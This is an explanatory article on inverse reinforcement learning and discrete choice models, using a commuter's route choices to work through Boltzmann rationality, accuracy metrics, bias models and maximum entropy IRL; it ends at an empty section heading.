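# Inverse reinforcement learning as a model of human choice: accuracy, reliability and safety limits

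## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a group of methods for working out what a person is trying to achieve from a record of what the person does. The record might hold the roads a driver takes, the job offers a worker accepts or the treatments a doctor orders. The methods use this record to estimate a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, higher for those the person wants more. Economists have estimated such functions under other names since around 1970. Computer scientists took up the problem at the end of the 1990s, and some later proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values. Preference models, which developers fit to people's comparisons of two options, are closely related.

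An estimated reward function predicts what people will do, and anyone can check those predictions against what they actually do. The check is easy to run but hard to interpret, because a model can be accurate for a city's drivers as a group and still be wrong about most of them individually. It can also be accurate on every ordinary day and fail on an unusual day when accuracy matters.

### A driver with two roads

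Ben drives to work every morning and can take either the motorway or the back streets. The *state* is everything relevant to his decision, such as the car's location, the time and the traffic. An *action* is something he can do in that state, such as turning onto the motorway. *Transitions* are the probabilities of what happens next, which is uncertain because Ben does not control the traffic. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 50 when jammed, and jams one morning in five, while the back streets always take 30. The *reward* is a number representing how much Ben likes each outcome. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so it describes how Ben drives but not why.

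If Ben cares only about time, his reward is minus the number of minutes. The motorway averages 26 minutes and wins by four. Now add a toll on the motorway that Ben minds as much as ten extra minutes. The motorway then costs him the equivalent of 36 minutes, and the back streets are better. Going from a reward to the best policy is the forward problem, and with one choice between two roads it is arithmetic. A real trip is a chain of turns, each of which changes what Ben can do next, so the quantity to maximise is the expected sum of rewards along the way:

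$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. States, actions, transitions, reward and discount factor make up a Markov decision process. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that finds good policies for such processes by trial and error.

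IRL works backwards from behaviour to reward. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) start with a Markov decision process without its reward function and a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and the actions the person took in them). The task is to find the reward function that best explains the behaviour. Ben's record covers a few months of mornings, and he takes the back streets nine times out of ten.

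Ben might choose the slow road because the motorway toll bothers him more than losing four minutes, or because the slow road has a bakery. He might also care only about minutes but believe that the motorway jams more than one morning in three. Since different rewards can explain the same behaviour, every method adds assumptions to make "best explains" precise. One of these is a choice rule that links reward to behaviour. The most common is Boltzmann rationality, under which people tend to take the better option but don't always do so, which allows for the one morning in ten when Ben takes the motorway.

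Behavioural cloning skips the reward and copies Ben's policy directly. This is simpler, but the copied policy can fail when the world changes. If the council closes a bridge on the back streets, a table of Ben's past turns has no entry for the detour, whereas a reward function still yields a route once someone enters the new map and solves the forward problem again. Arora and Doshi count this among the main attractions of IRL. The advantage depends on having picked the right reward from the many that fitted the old map. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe an autonomous car whose designers estimate a reward from city driving and fail to separate the driver's preferences from the way city traffic moves. The car may do well in the city and badly on country roads.

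### From control theory to human values

The oldest ancestor of IRL comes from engineering. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when an existing linear controller is the best possible one for some cost function. Rawat and Rust trace inverse optimal control back to that work. *From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning* (Ab Azar, Shahmansoorian and Davoudi, 2020) treats IRL as the modern branch of the same subject, which seems right given Kalman's question. Arora and Doshi, however, use "inverse optimal control" more narrowly, for methods that learn a mapping from states to actions.

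Economists came to this problem by studying transport. Daniel McFadden, building on work in psychology, found a practical way to estimate from people's choices how much they care about things like cost and travel time. In his models, each person picks the option with the highest utility, but the researcher can't observe all of that utility, so the choice looks partly random. In Access Magazine, McFadden recalled wanting an "acid test" of whether the method could forecast demand for a kind of transport that did not yet exist. The Bay Area Rapid Transit railway was then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that 15% of the area's travellers would use it, while McFadden's model predicted 6.3%. According to the economist David R. Henderson, the actual figure was 6.2%. McFadden's forecast was impressively close, but it was a single figure for a whole region, so errors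 about individual travellers could have cancelled out.

John Rust extended McFadden's models in 1987 from single choices to sequences of choices, in which each action changes the options available later. Economists call this structural estimation because researchers try to recover the preferences and beliefs behind people's behaviour instead of only summarising the behaviour. As with the closed bridge, the aim is to predict what people will do under conditions that past data barely covers. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that there was almost no evidence of what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how those owners would behave under other taxes. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel could leave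 most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions, but this has not been tested in practice.

Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised it in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and suggested modelling human and animal behaviour as one possible use. In 2000, he and Andrew Ng published the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of their three algorithms need the person's complete policy, while the third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is what anyone would have in practice. All three assume that the observed behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally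 good. As a heuristic, they preferred the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

Rawat and Rust and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) both point out that economists and computer scientists were working on nearly the same mathematics in different vocabularies. Economists mostly wanted to forecast the effects of policies and compare people's welfare under them, while computer scientists wanted machines that could drive or fly without a programmer writing down the goal. Arora and Doshi show why writing down a goal is hard, using the example of a car merging onto a motorway. A simple rule gives the car a point for matching the speed of the traffic and takes one away for failing to. That rule leaves out how close the car may cut in front of the one behind, and each such omission needs more tuning by hand.

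In a later talk at a Future of Life Institute conference, Russell (2017) put the idea to a much broader use. He proposed that a robot's only objective should be to realise human values, that it should start out uncertain what those values are, and that human behaviour is the best source of information about them. He restates the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* with "preferences" in place of "values". If the proposal works, nobody has to write the goal down. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, call IRL a promising approach overall, but note that nobody ever observes a human reward function directly, so no dataset contains the right answer to compare with. Some critics go further and hold that behaviour alone cannot reveal goals.

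### Predicting, imitating and helping

How good an estimated reward has to be depends on its use. Suppose the city opens a toll-free tunnel that would get Ben to work in 15 minutes, but Ben has not heard of it.

A transport planner forecasting tomorrow's traffic on the back streets should predict that Ben will take them. That prediction is correct partly because of Ben's ignorance. Any reward function that gives the right probabilities will do for this purpose, and the planner doesn't need to know whether the toll or the bakery explains Ben's route, at least until the tolls change.

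In imitation, the goal is instead for a machine to do the task as well as the person does. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that this is possible without finding the person's true reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the trip, such as minutes driven and tolls paid, with weights $w$. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ lists the expected total of each feature under that policy. A machine whose totals match the expert's earns the same value whatever the weights are, so it does not need to know them. In a well-known application, researchers used IRL to learn an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the resulting reward until it could perform advanced manoeuvres. Matching the demonstrator is a sensible goal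 when the demonstrator is an expert, but a machine that imitated Ben would drive past the tunnel every morning, as he does.

A system meant to help Ben should tell him about the tunnel. That means recommending something other than his usual route, which is justified only if the system has worked out that he avoids the motorway because of the toll and would be happy with a free road that saves time. If he drives the back streets for the bakery, or because he hates being underground, the same advice is a nuisance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this use as a game between a human and a robot, in which the human's reward function determines both players' payoffs and the robot does not know that function at the start. Helping, which is the use Russell's proposal needs, is the most demanding of these uses because the reward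 has to be right about situations in which the person has never acted, or has acted by mistake.

Large-scale route advice already combines some imitation of travellers with some help for them. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers at Google fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. They report a 16–24% improvement in global route quality and believe this is the largest published application of IRL. Improving routes across the whole service is a real achievement, but it doesn't show how well the function describes any particular traveller.

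### Scoring the predictions

A second driver, Ana, likes the motorway. Over ten mornings, she takes it nine times and Ben takes it once, so together they use it for 10 of their 20 trips. We could have forecast these trips in three ways.

| Probability of taking the motorway | Forecast share on motorway | Choices correct | Log-likelihood | Calibrated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% for both | 50% | 50% (by coin toss) | −13.9 | yes |
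| 90% for Ana, 10% for Ben | 50% | 90% | −6.5 | yes |
| 99% for Ana, 1% for Ben | 50% | 90% | −9.4 | no |

*Percentage correct* is how often people choose the option to which the model gave the higher probability. It doesn't depend on how high that probability was, which is why the last two forecasts tie at 18 out of 20.

*Log-likelihood* takes confidence into account. It is the sum, over all mornings, of the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the road the driver took. The total is zero for a model that was certain and always right, and negative otherwise. A choice the model gave 90% lowers the total by about 0.1, one it gave 10% by 2.3, and one it gave 1% by 4.6. The 90/10 forecast therefore scores $18\ln 0.9 + 2\ln 0.1 \approx -6.5$. The 99/1 forecast scores lower because it gains a little on the 18 ordinary mornings but loses far more on the two surprises.

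A model is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. The 99/1 forecast is poorly calibrated, because the choices it gave 99% happened on only 90% of mornings. The 50/50 forecast is perfectly calibrated, because it gave the motorway 50% on 20 occasions and a driver took it on 10 of them. So a model can be perfectly calibrated over a group even if its forecasts contain no information about the individuals in it.

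The forecast share in the table measures *aggregate accuracy*, which is how well a model predicts the average choice, or choices averaged over many people and situations. All three forecasts get this average exactly right. McFadden's railway forecast was accurate in this sense, which is what a planner deciding how many trains to buy needs. *Individual-level accuracy* is how well a model predicts what one identified person will choose, and the 50/50 forecast is useless for that. Sometimes the limitation comes from the data, whatever model is fitted to them. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a candidate whose support rises by two points between two polls of different people. Perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6% switched to her and 4% switched away, and the polls cannot show which. Much of the behavioural data that internet services hold has the same form, with short snapshots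 of many people and few long records of any one of them.

Neither kind of accuracy measures how much harm a mistake does. Suppose that on one morning in a thousand Ben has a passenger with chest pains, the motorway is clear, and the hospital is ten minutes closer that way. He takes the motorway without thinking about the toll. The model, fitted to his ordinary mornings, had given that choice a probability of 10%. This error barely changes either score. Over the thousand mornings, the percentage correct falls by less than a tenth of a point, and the log-likelihood drops by 2.3 on top of the roughly 325 already lost to ordinary variation. But a car that drove itself using that model would have taken the back streets. *Performance in rare high-stakes cases* therefore needs its own test, and good averages are weak evidence of passing it because they include so few of these cases.

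Arora and Doshi run into the same difficulty when they ask how to measure the accuracy of IRL. Comparing the estimated and true rewards number by number doesn't work, because different numbers can lead to the same best policy, as when every reward is multiplied by the same positive constant. Comparing the two policies is better, but a difference in a single state can ruin the task while barely changing the score. They settle on the difference in value, which is how much worse the person does, by their own true reward, when the learned policy replaces the real one. The value lost by acting on an inferred reward instead of the true one is called *regret*, and it is the right quantity for judging a system that is supposed to help. Computing regret requires the true reward, which the experimenter knows in a simulation because they wrote it. Ben's true reward is unknown, since it is what IRL was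 being used to find.

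## The choice rule: from rewards to predicted choices

A reward function on its own doesn't predict how often Ben will take each road. If he only wants to spend less time driving and is perfectly rational, he will always choose a 30-minute road over a 32-minute one. But real drivers sometimes take the slower road, and a method that assumed perfect rationality would have to treat a single slow trip as proof that Ben doesn't mind the extra minutes. A choice rule avoids this by turning rewards into probabilities, so an occasional slow trip is only weak evidence that he doesn't mind them.

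### Boltzmann rationality

Boltzmann rationality makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

Here $V(a)$ is the value of option $a$ (its reward plus whatever rewards it leads to later), the sum runs over every available option, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. With only two options the formula simplifies to

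$$P(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(V(a)-V(b))}}$$

Suppose one route is 2 minutes faster than the other and $\beta$ is 1 per minute. Ben takes the faster route with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%, and the slower one on the other 12% of mornings. Only the gap matters, so the rule gives the same 88% whether the routes take 5 and 7 minutes or 50 and 52. Other values of $\beta$ give these chances of taking the faster route:

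| $\beta$ (per minute) | 1 minute faster | 2 minutes faster | 6 minutes faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.37 | 59% | 68% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

When $\beta$ is zero, the choice is random however large the gap. As $\beta$ grows, choices approach perfect rationality, which is why Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call it the rationality constant. Each extra minute the slower route takes multiplies the odds of choosing the faster one by $e^{\beta}$, so mistakes become exponentially rarer as they waste more time.

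Ben's record gives a rough value for his $\beta$. With the toll counted as 10 minutes, the motorway is equivalent to a 36-minute drive, against 30 minutes for the back streets, and he takes the back streets nine times out of ten. Odds of nine to one and a gap of 6 minutes imply $\beta=\ln 9/6\approx 0.37$ per minute. But the same record fits a $\beta$ of 1 if Ben minds the toll as much as 6 extra minutes instead of 10, because choices between one pair of roads determine only the product of $\beta$ and the gap. A common solution is to fix $\beta$ at 1 and include its effect in the scale of the rewards.

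### Where the formula comes from

The formula comes from both psychology and economics. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. If Ben takes the motorway three times as often as the back streets, he should still do so after the council opens a third road, even though that road takes trips from both. It follows that each option has a positive number $v$ measuring its desirability, and that the probability of choosing it is its $v$ divided by the total for all the options. In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) prove that when the options are varied enough, this is the only rule that satisfies a closely related independence condition.

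*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) sets out a further assumption, not required by Luce's axiom, that desirability $v$ is the exponential of reward. Under this assumption, if roadworks add five minutes to every route, every $v$ shrinks by the same factor and the probabilities don't change.

Economists derive the same formula without assuming that people choose at random. They assume that Ben always takes the road with the highest utility, but that the researcher can't see everything that affects it, such as a craving for bread or a song he wants to finish. They represent these unseen influences as an error term added to each option's utility. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, assumes that the errors are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. The probability that an option has the highest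 utility is then exactly the Boltzmann formula, which economists call the multinomial logit model. In this model, a higher $\beta$ means that the unseen influences vary less. The variance of each error is $\pi^2/(6\beta^2)$, according to TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, so a $\beta$ of 1 per minute means that the unseen influences have a standard deviation of about 1.3 minutes per road.

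The two accounts predict the same choices but describe Ben differently. In *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) favour the economists' account because, they argue, drivers don't really pick their routes by chance. Gul and colleagues cite some evidence for the other account, an experiment by Sippel in which 11 of 12 subjects chose differently when they faced the same options again, although their circumstances could have changed a little in between. The difference matters for a system meant to help Ben, which should steer him back to the fast road if he took the slow one by mistake but leave him alone if he took it to buy bread.

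### Comparing two answers

Preference models use the same rule with two options. Their standard form is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each item a positive strength $p$ and makes the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ equal to $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. That is Luce's formula for a pair. Setting each strength to $e^{r}$, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does, gives

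$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

This is the formula for Ben's two roads with $\beta$ fixed at 1. A chatbot answer that scores 2 points higher than another should win 88% of comparisons, just as Ben took the faster road on 88% of mornings.

Statisticians also use the model to rate players from the results of their games. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the two uses have different justifications. For games, the justification is that the players' abilities are fixed and the result is partly luck. Paul Christiano and colleagues, who fitted a reward to human comparisons in 2017, instead justified the model by Luce's theory of how people choose.

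That theory can fit only some patterns of choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions, including that each answer has a single score and that judges don't differ, and notes that real comparisons often violate them. Suppose answer A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. Each gap is 2 points, so A must lead C by 4 points and beat it 98% of the time. If A beats C only 80% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results. If half the judges always prefer a short answer and the other half always prefer a long one, the model gives the two answers equal scores, as if everyone were indifferent.

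### Single turns or whole routes

A trip to work is a series of turns, and the researcher has to decide what Ben is choosing between. The choice rule can apply at every junction, where Ben picks a turn according to the value of the best route that follows it. Or it can apply once, to whole routes:

$$P(\text{route})=\frac{e^{\text{total reward of the route}}}{\sum_{\text{all routes}}e^{\text{total reward}}}$$

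Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for assigning probabilities to whole routes rather than turn by turn. Their example is a small map with three equally good paths from A to B. One path leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road out of A and split later. The turn-by-turn rule gives 50% to each of the two equally good roads out of A, then splits the shared road's 50% equally, so the paths get 50%, 25% and 25%. The whole-route rule gives each path one third. The turn-by-turn rule also gives different shares for the return trip from B to A, even though the roads are the same.

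This can make the slowest path the most likely prediction. If the path with its own road takes half a minute longer than the other two, and $\beta$ is 1 per minute, the turn-by-turn rule gives it a probability of 38% and the two faster paths 31% each. The whole-route rule gives the slow path 23% and the faster ones 38% each.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the rules on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, predicting 7,403 trips held out of the fitting. The whole-route model's top prediction shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the turn-by-turn model and 72.4% for a prediction based on travel times alone. Choosing the better rule therefore improved the predictions much less than learning the drivers' preferences did. The whole-route model also assigned the drivers' actual routes almost three times as much probability on average. Some of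 that advantage may arise because the researchers restricted this model to a limited set of reasonably good routes, which leaves more probability for each one.

The whole-route rule has its own weakness when outcomes are uncertain. Ziebart and colleagues could not compute the exact version in that case, so they assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and used an approximation that multiplies each path's exponential by the probability of the events along it. Suppose the motorway has no toll and takes 20 minutes on half of mornings and 50 on the other half, an average of 35, while the back streets always take 30. With $\beta$ at 1 per minute, the approximation favours the motorway by about 11,000 to 1, because the exponential for the 20-minute trip is far larger than the other two. A rule that compared averages would favour the back streets by about 150 to 1. The approximation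 is reasonable when travel times are fixed, but it is a poor guide to how Ben handles risk.

### Near-copies of the same option

Boltzmann rationality also predicts poorly when some options are nearly the same. Ben has two equally good routes and takes each half the time. The council then splits one of them into two parallel lanes with separate names, equally fast and a few metres apart. Nothing Ben cares about has changed, but the rule now gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, so the predicted share of the split route rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

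Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's theory in 1960, and it became known as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Rodríguez's *The Conditional Logit Model* gives a numerical example. Half of a town's travellers take the train, a quarter the red bus and a quarter the blue bus, and bus passengers don't care about the colour. When the blue bus stops running, its passengers should move to the red bus, leaving travellers evenly split between train and bus. But Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the train and the red bus at two to one, so the model predicts that two thirds of the blue bus's passengers will switch to the train.

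The economists' account explains the error. Independent error terms mean that each copy gets a fresh draw of hidden influences and so another chance of coming out on top. But two buses on the same street share most of what the researcher can't see. McFadden's remedy, the nested logit model, puts similar options into a group and adds a number $\sigma$ for how alike they are. For one separate route and a group of two, all equally good, the separate route's share is

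$$P=\frac{1}{1+2^{\,1-\sigma}}$$

This is one third when $\sigma$ is 0 (the ordinary logit), 41% when $\sigma$ is 0.5, and close to one half as $\sigma$ approaches 1. The researcher still has to decide which options belong together. This is easy for buses but hard for a robot arm's path, which can vary by any amount in any direction.

The near-copies problem also complicates the case for applying the choice rule to whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues treat the 50, 25 and 25% split as a flaw, but it is the more sensible split if the two paths that share a road also run side by side for most of the way. The turn-by-turn rule produces it only by accident, though, because the split depends on where the roads fork.

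Bobu and colleagues built a rule, which they named LESS, that needs no groups. It divides the Boltzmann weight of each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

$$P(\xi)\propto\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}s(\xi,\xi')}$$

Here $\xi$ is a path and $s$ is a similarity score that is highest for identical paths and falls towards zero as their features diverge. If the two new lanes count as copies, each has a crowding of 2 and the other route has a crowding of 1. Each lane then gets a weight of 1/2 and the other route gets a weight of 1, so the other route keeps its probability of 1/2. This extends Gul and colleagues' attribute rule, under which a person first chooses an attribute, such as "bus", and then one of the options that have it.

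To test LESS, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and asked them to pick a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw a path on the left and an equally long one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group saw the same two paths plus two more that were similar to the one on the right. Boltzmann rationality predicted that the left path's share would fall to 23%, and LESS predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which is good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction. But the second group had only 37 usable participants, so the extra paths could have had no effect or a moderate one. The experiment also tested only one simple task, with nothing at stake.

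The same researchers also used LESS to infer rewards, with mixed results. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the researchers tested whether LESS and Boltzmann rationality gave stable inferences when the sample of alternative paths changed. With one person's demonstration and a small sample, LESS was more stable in two of the three tasks. With everyone's demonstrations pooled, Boltzmann rationality was more stable. Neither result shows which rule inferred the right reward, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

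### Rules for systematic errors

Boltzmann rationality, LESS and the nested logit all treat Ben's errors as noise around a sensible plan. Psychologists have found many errors that repeatedly go in the same direction. Chan and colleagues organise these around the Bellman equation, which defines how a perfect planner values a situation:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

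For each action, the planner calculates the immediate reward plus the discounted future value, averaged over the possible next states $s'$. It then picks the action with the highest average. Boltzmann rationality softens this last step by making higher-value actions more likely instead of always picking the best one. Each of the other rules changes a different part of the calculation, and a researcher can still add Boltzmann noise to it.

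| Rule | What it changes | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospect theory | Rewards | Losses hurt more than equal gains please |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounting | Impatience is strongest about the near future |
| Limited planning | Number of steps considered | The person ignores distant consequences |
| Optimism or pessimism | Probabilities | Good or bad outcomes seem too likely |
| Illusion of control | Probabilities | Likely outcomes seem almost certain |
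| Extremal | Sum of rewards | The best moment counts, not the total |

*Prospect theory*, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people value gains and losses. In Chan and colleagues' version, a gain of $r$ feels like $\log(1+r)$ and a loss of the same size feels like $-c\log(1+r)$, where $c$ is the strength of loss aversion. A perfect planner accepts an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 10, because the average is a gain of 10. A person with $c=2$ refuses, because the gain feels like 3.4 and the loss like −4.8.

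The original theory also lets people misjudge the importance of probabilities, which this version leaves out. Maurice Allais showed in 1953 why this matters. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The difference in expected value between the two options is the same in both pairs, whatever each sum is worth to the person. So Boltzmann rationality must predict the same percentages for both pairs at every $\beta$, even after rescaling gains and losses.

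*Hyperbolic discounting* describes people who change their minds as a reward gets closer. A simple form divides a reward by $1+kt$, where $t$ is the delay and $k$ is the degree of impatience. If $k$ is 1 per day, 10 points today beat 15 tomorrow, which are worth 7.5 today. If both rewards are ten days further away, the smaller is worth 0.9 and the larger 1.25, so the preference reverses. A constant discount factor $\gamma$ can't produce this reversal, because each extra day reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues use a formula that works backwards one step at a time. It makes value fall steeply at first and then more slowly, as in hyperbolic discounting, but it can't produce the reversal either.

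*Limited planning* stops the calculation after $h$ steps. A driver with $h=1$ takes whichever turn looks best now, even if it leads straight into a queue, and will make the same choice next time. Such mistakes can reveal preferences. In Chan and colleagues' driving example, a perfect planner merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, so watching them reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like speed. However, this evidence comes from simulated people, and a researcher can interpret the mistake correctly only if they know the driver is short-sighted.

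*Optimism and pessimism* change what the person expects. Chan and colleagues multiply the probability of each outcome by an exponential of its value, with a parameter $\omega$ that is negative for pessimists. Ben's motorway jams one morning in five. With $\omega=-0.05$ per minute, he acts as though it jams on 53% of mornings and the average motorway trip takes 36 minutes. He would take the back streets even if the motorway had no toll, and a researcher who assumed he knew the true odds would wrongly conclude he was avoiding something else about the motorway.

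A lower $\beta$ allows for more mistakes of any kind, but it doesn't represent all of these biases well. It makes Ben's choices more random, whereas a pessimistic Ben avoids the motorway quite consistently. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) used simulated people to compare a $\beta$ fixed at 1 with one fitted to their behaviour. It found that the two did about equally well for optimism bias, and that regret grew under both as the bias got stronger.

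## Estimating a reward from recorded behaviour

A choice rule predicts behaviour from a specified reward function. To estimate the reward function from behaviour, a researcher starts with a guess, predicts what people would do if it were right, and adjusts it to bring the predictions closer to the recorded behaviour. Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues tested on Pittsburgh taxi drivers, is the best-known version of this procedure. It applies Boltzmann rationality to whole routes, with $\beta$ fixed at 1.

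### Maximum entropy IRL step by step

The researcher first chooses *features*, which are measurable properties of a stretch of road, such as its length, its speed limit or the left turn needed to enter it. Adding up each feature along a route gives the route's feature counts $f$. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, the reward is a weighted sum of these counts:

$$R(\text{route})=\theta\cdot f(\text{route})$$

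The weights $\theta$ are what the researcher wants to find.

Suppose Ben has two ways to drive to the supermarket. Both begin with a left turn that leads to the same junction. From there, the main road goes straight to the supermarket, while the side streets need two more left turns, for a total of three. Ben took the main road on 80 of 100 recorded trips. The number of left turns is the only feature in the reward, so there is only one weight to estimate.

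A good weight gives the recorded trips a high probability. The average log-likelihood of $m$ trips is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[\theta\cdot f(\text{trip}_i)-\log Z(\theta)\bigr]$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\theta\cdot f}$ over all possible routes. The researcher needs to know which way to change the weights to raise $L$, and the gradient has a simple form:

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_{\text{routes}}P(\text{route})\,f(\text{route})$$

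Here $\tilde f$ is the average feature count in the record, and the sum is the average count that the model predicts. The gradient is therefore the observed count minus the predicted count. If the model predicts too many left turns, their weight should go down.

Ben's trips average $0.8\times1+0.2\times3=1.4$ left turns. An untrained model with a weight of zero treats the two routes as equally likely and predicts 2.0. The gradient is −0.6. If the researcher adds the whole gradient to the weight each time, the fit proceeds like this:

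| Round | Weight per left turn | Predicted share on main road | Predicted left turns | Observed minus predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 50% | 2.00 | −0.60 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 77% | 1.46 | −0.06 |
| 2 | −0.66 | 79% | 1.42 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.68 | 80% | 1.41 | −0.01 |
| Limit | −0.69 | 80% | 1.40 | 0 |

With a weight of −0.69 per left turn, the two extra left turns make the side streets a quarter as likely as the main road, which matches Ben's record. The fit doesn't distinguish a dislike of left turns from a dislike of, say, the narrow streets they lead to.

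Predicting the average number of left turns was easy because there were only two routes. On a real map the number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the trip. If Ben drives past 20 blocks and can pass each one on either side, he has more than a million routes. The algorithm avoids listing them by sweeping across the map twice.

The *backward pass* works from the destination back to the start. It gives each junction a number $Z$, the total of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over every way of finishing the trip from there. The destination's $Z$ is 1. At any other junction, each road out contributes $e^{\text{reward of the road}}$ times the $Z$ of the place it leads to, and $Z$ is the sum of these contributions. With a weight of −0.69, each left turn multiplies a contribution by one half. At Ben's junction the main road contributes 1 and the side streets contribute $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$,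 so $Z$ is 1.25. Dividing each contribution by $Z$ gives a probability of 80% for the main road and 20% for the side streets.

The *forward pass* sends one imaginary trip from the start and divides it at each junction according to those probabilities. In Ben's case, the whole trip takes the first left turn and 20% of it takes two more, so the expected number of left turns is $1+0.2\times2=1.4$. That matches the record, so the gradient is zero and the fitting stops. For the drive past 20 blocks, each pass handles 40 stretches of road instead of a million routes.

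The method is named for how it chooses among models that match the record equally well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, give the example of a driver whose trips over a month include 136.3 miles of interstate and 12 bridges. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip drives in circles for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges. The principle of maximum entropy rules this out by selecting, from all the probability distributions that match the counts, the one that spreads probability most evenly over routes, so the model shows no preference that the counts don't require. That distribution is the Boltzmann rule for whole routes, and maximising the likelihood finds its weights.

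When the result of every turn is certain, the log-likelihood has no false peaks, so the researcher can start from any guess. But the fit can still fail. If Ben had taken the main road on all 100 trips, no finite weight would predict exactly 1.0 left turns, and the weight would keep falling without settling on a value. Researchers prevent this by adding a penalty for weights far from zero, which also makes a model with many features less likely to overfit the trips in its training data.

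Loops can cause a different failure, because a driver could go round the block any number of times, which gives $Z$ infinitely many terms. The sum stays finite only if the terms for longer routes shrink faster than the number of routes grows. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues proved in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2024) that the sum becomes infinite when the penalty for driving is too small, and they saw their own fits become unstable as rewards approached zero.

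### Bayesian and maximum-margin methods

Maximum entropy IRL gives a single set of weights and no measure of their uncertainty. *Bayesian IRL* starts with a prior, which states how plausible each reward function is before anyone looks at the behaviour, and updates it with each recorded choice. Suppose a researcher considers only two weights for left turns, 0 and −0.69, and thinks them equally plausible. After ten trips, eight of them on the main road, the weight of −0.69 has a probability of 87%. The weight of 0 still has a probability of 13%, because ten trips are too few to rule it out. Bayesian IRL usually applies the choice rule turn by turn. Many versions also keep only the most probable reward, which discards the information about uncertainty.

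*Maximum-margin* methods look for weights under which each recorded route scores higher than every alternative by a set margin. They are fast because they need only an ordinary route finder, but they produce no probabilities. They also work poorly for inconsistent people, because no weight can make each of Ben's two routes score higher than the other. In its simplest form, the method sets the weight on left turns so that the main road scores higher by exactly the required margin, so it would choose the same weight whether Ben took the main road on 60% or 95% of his trips.

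### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

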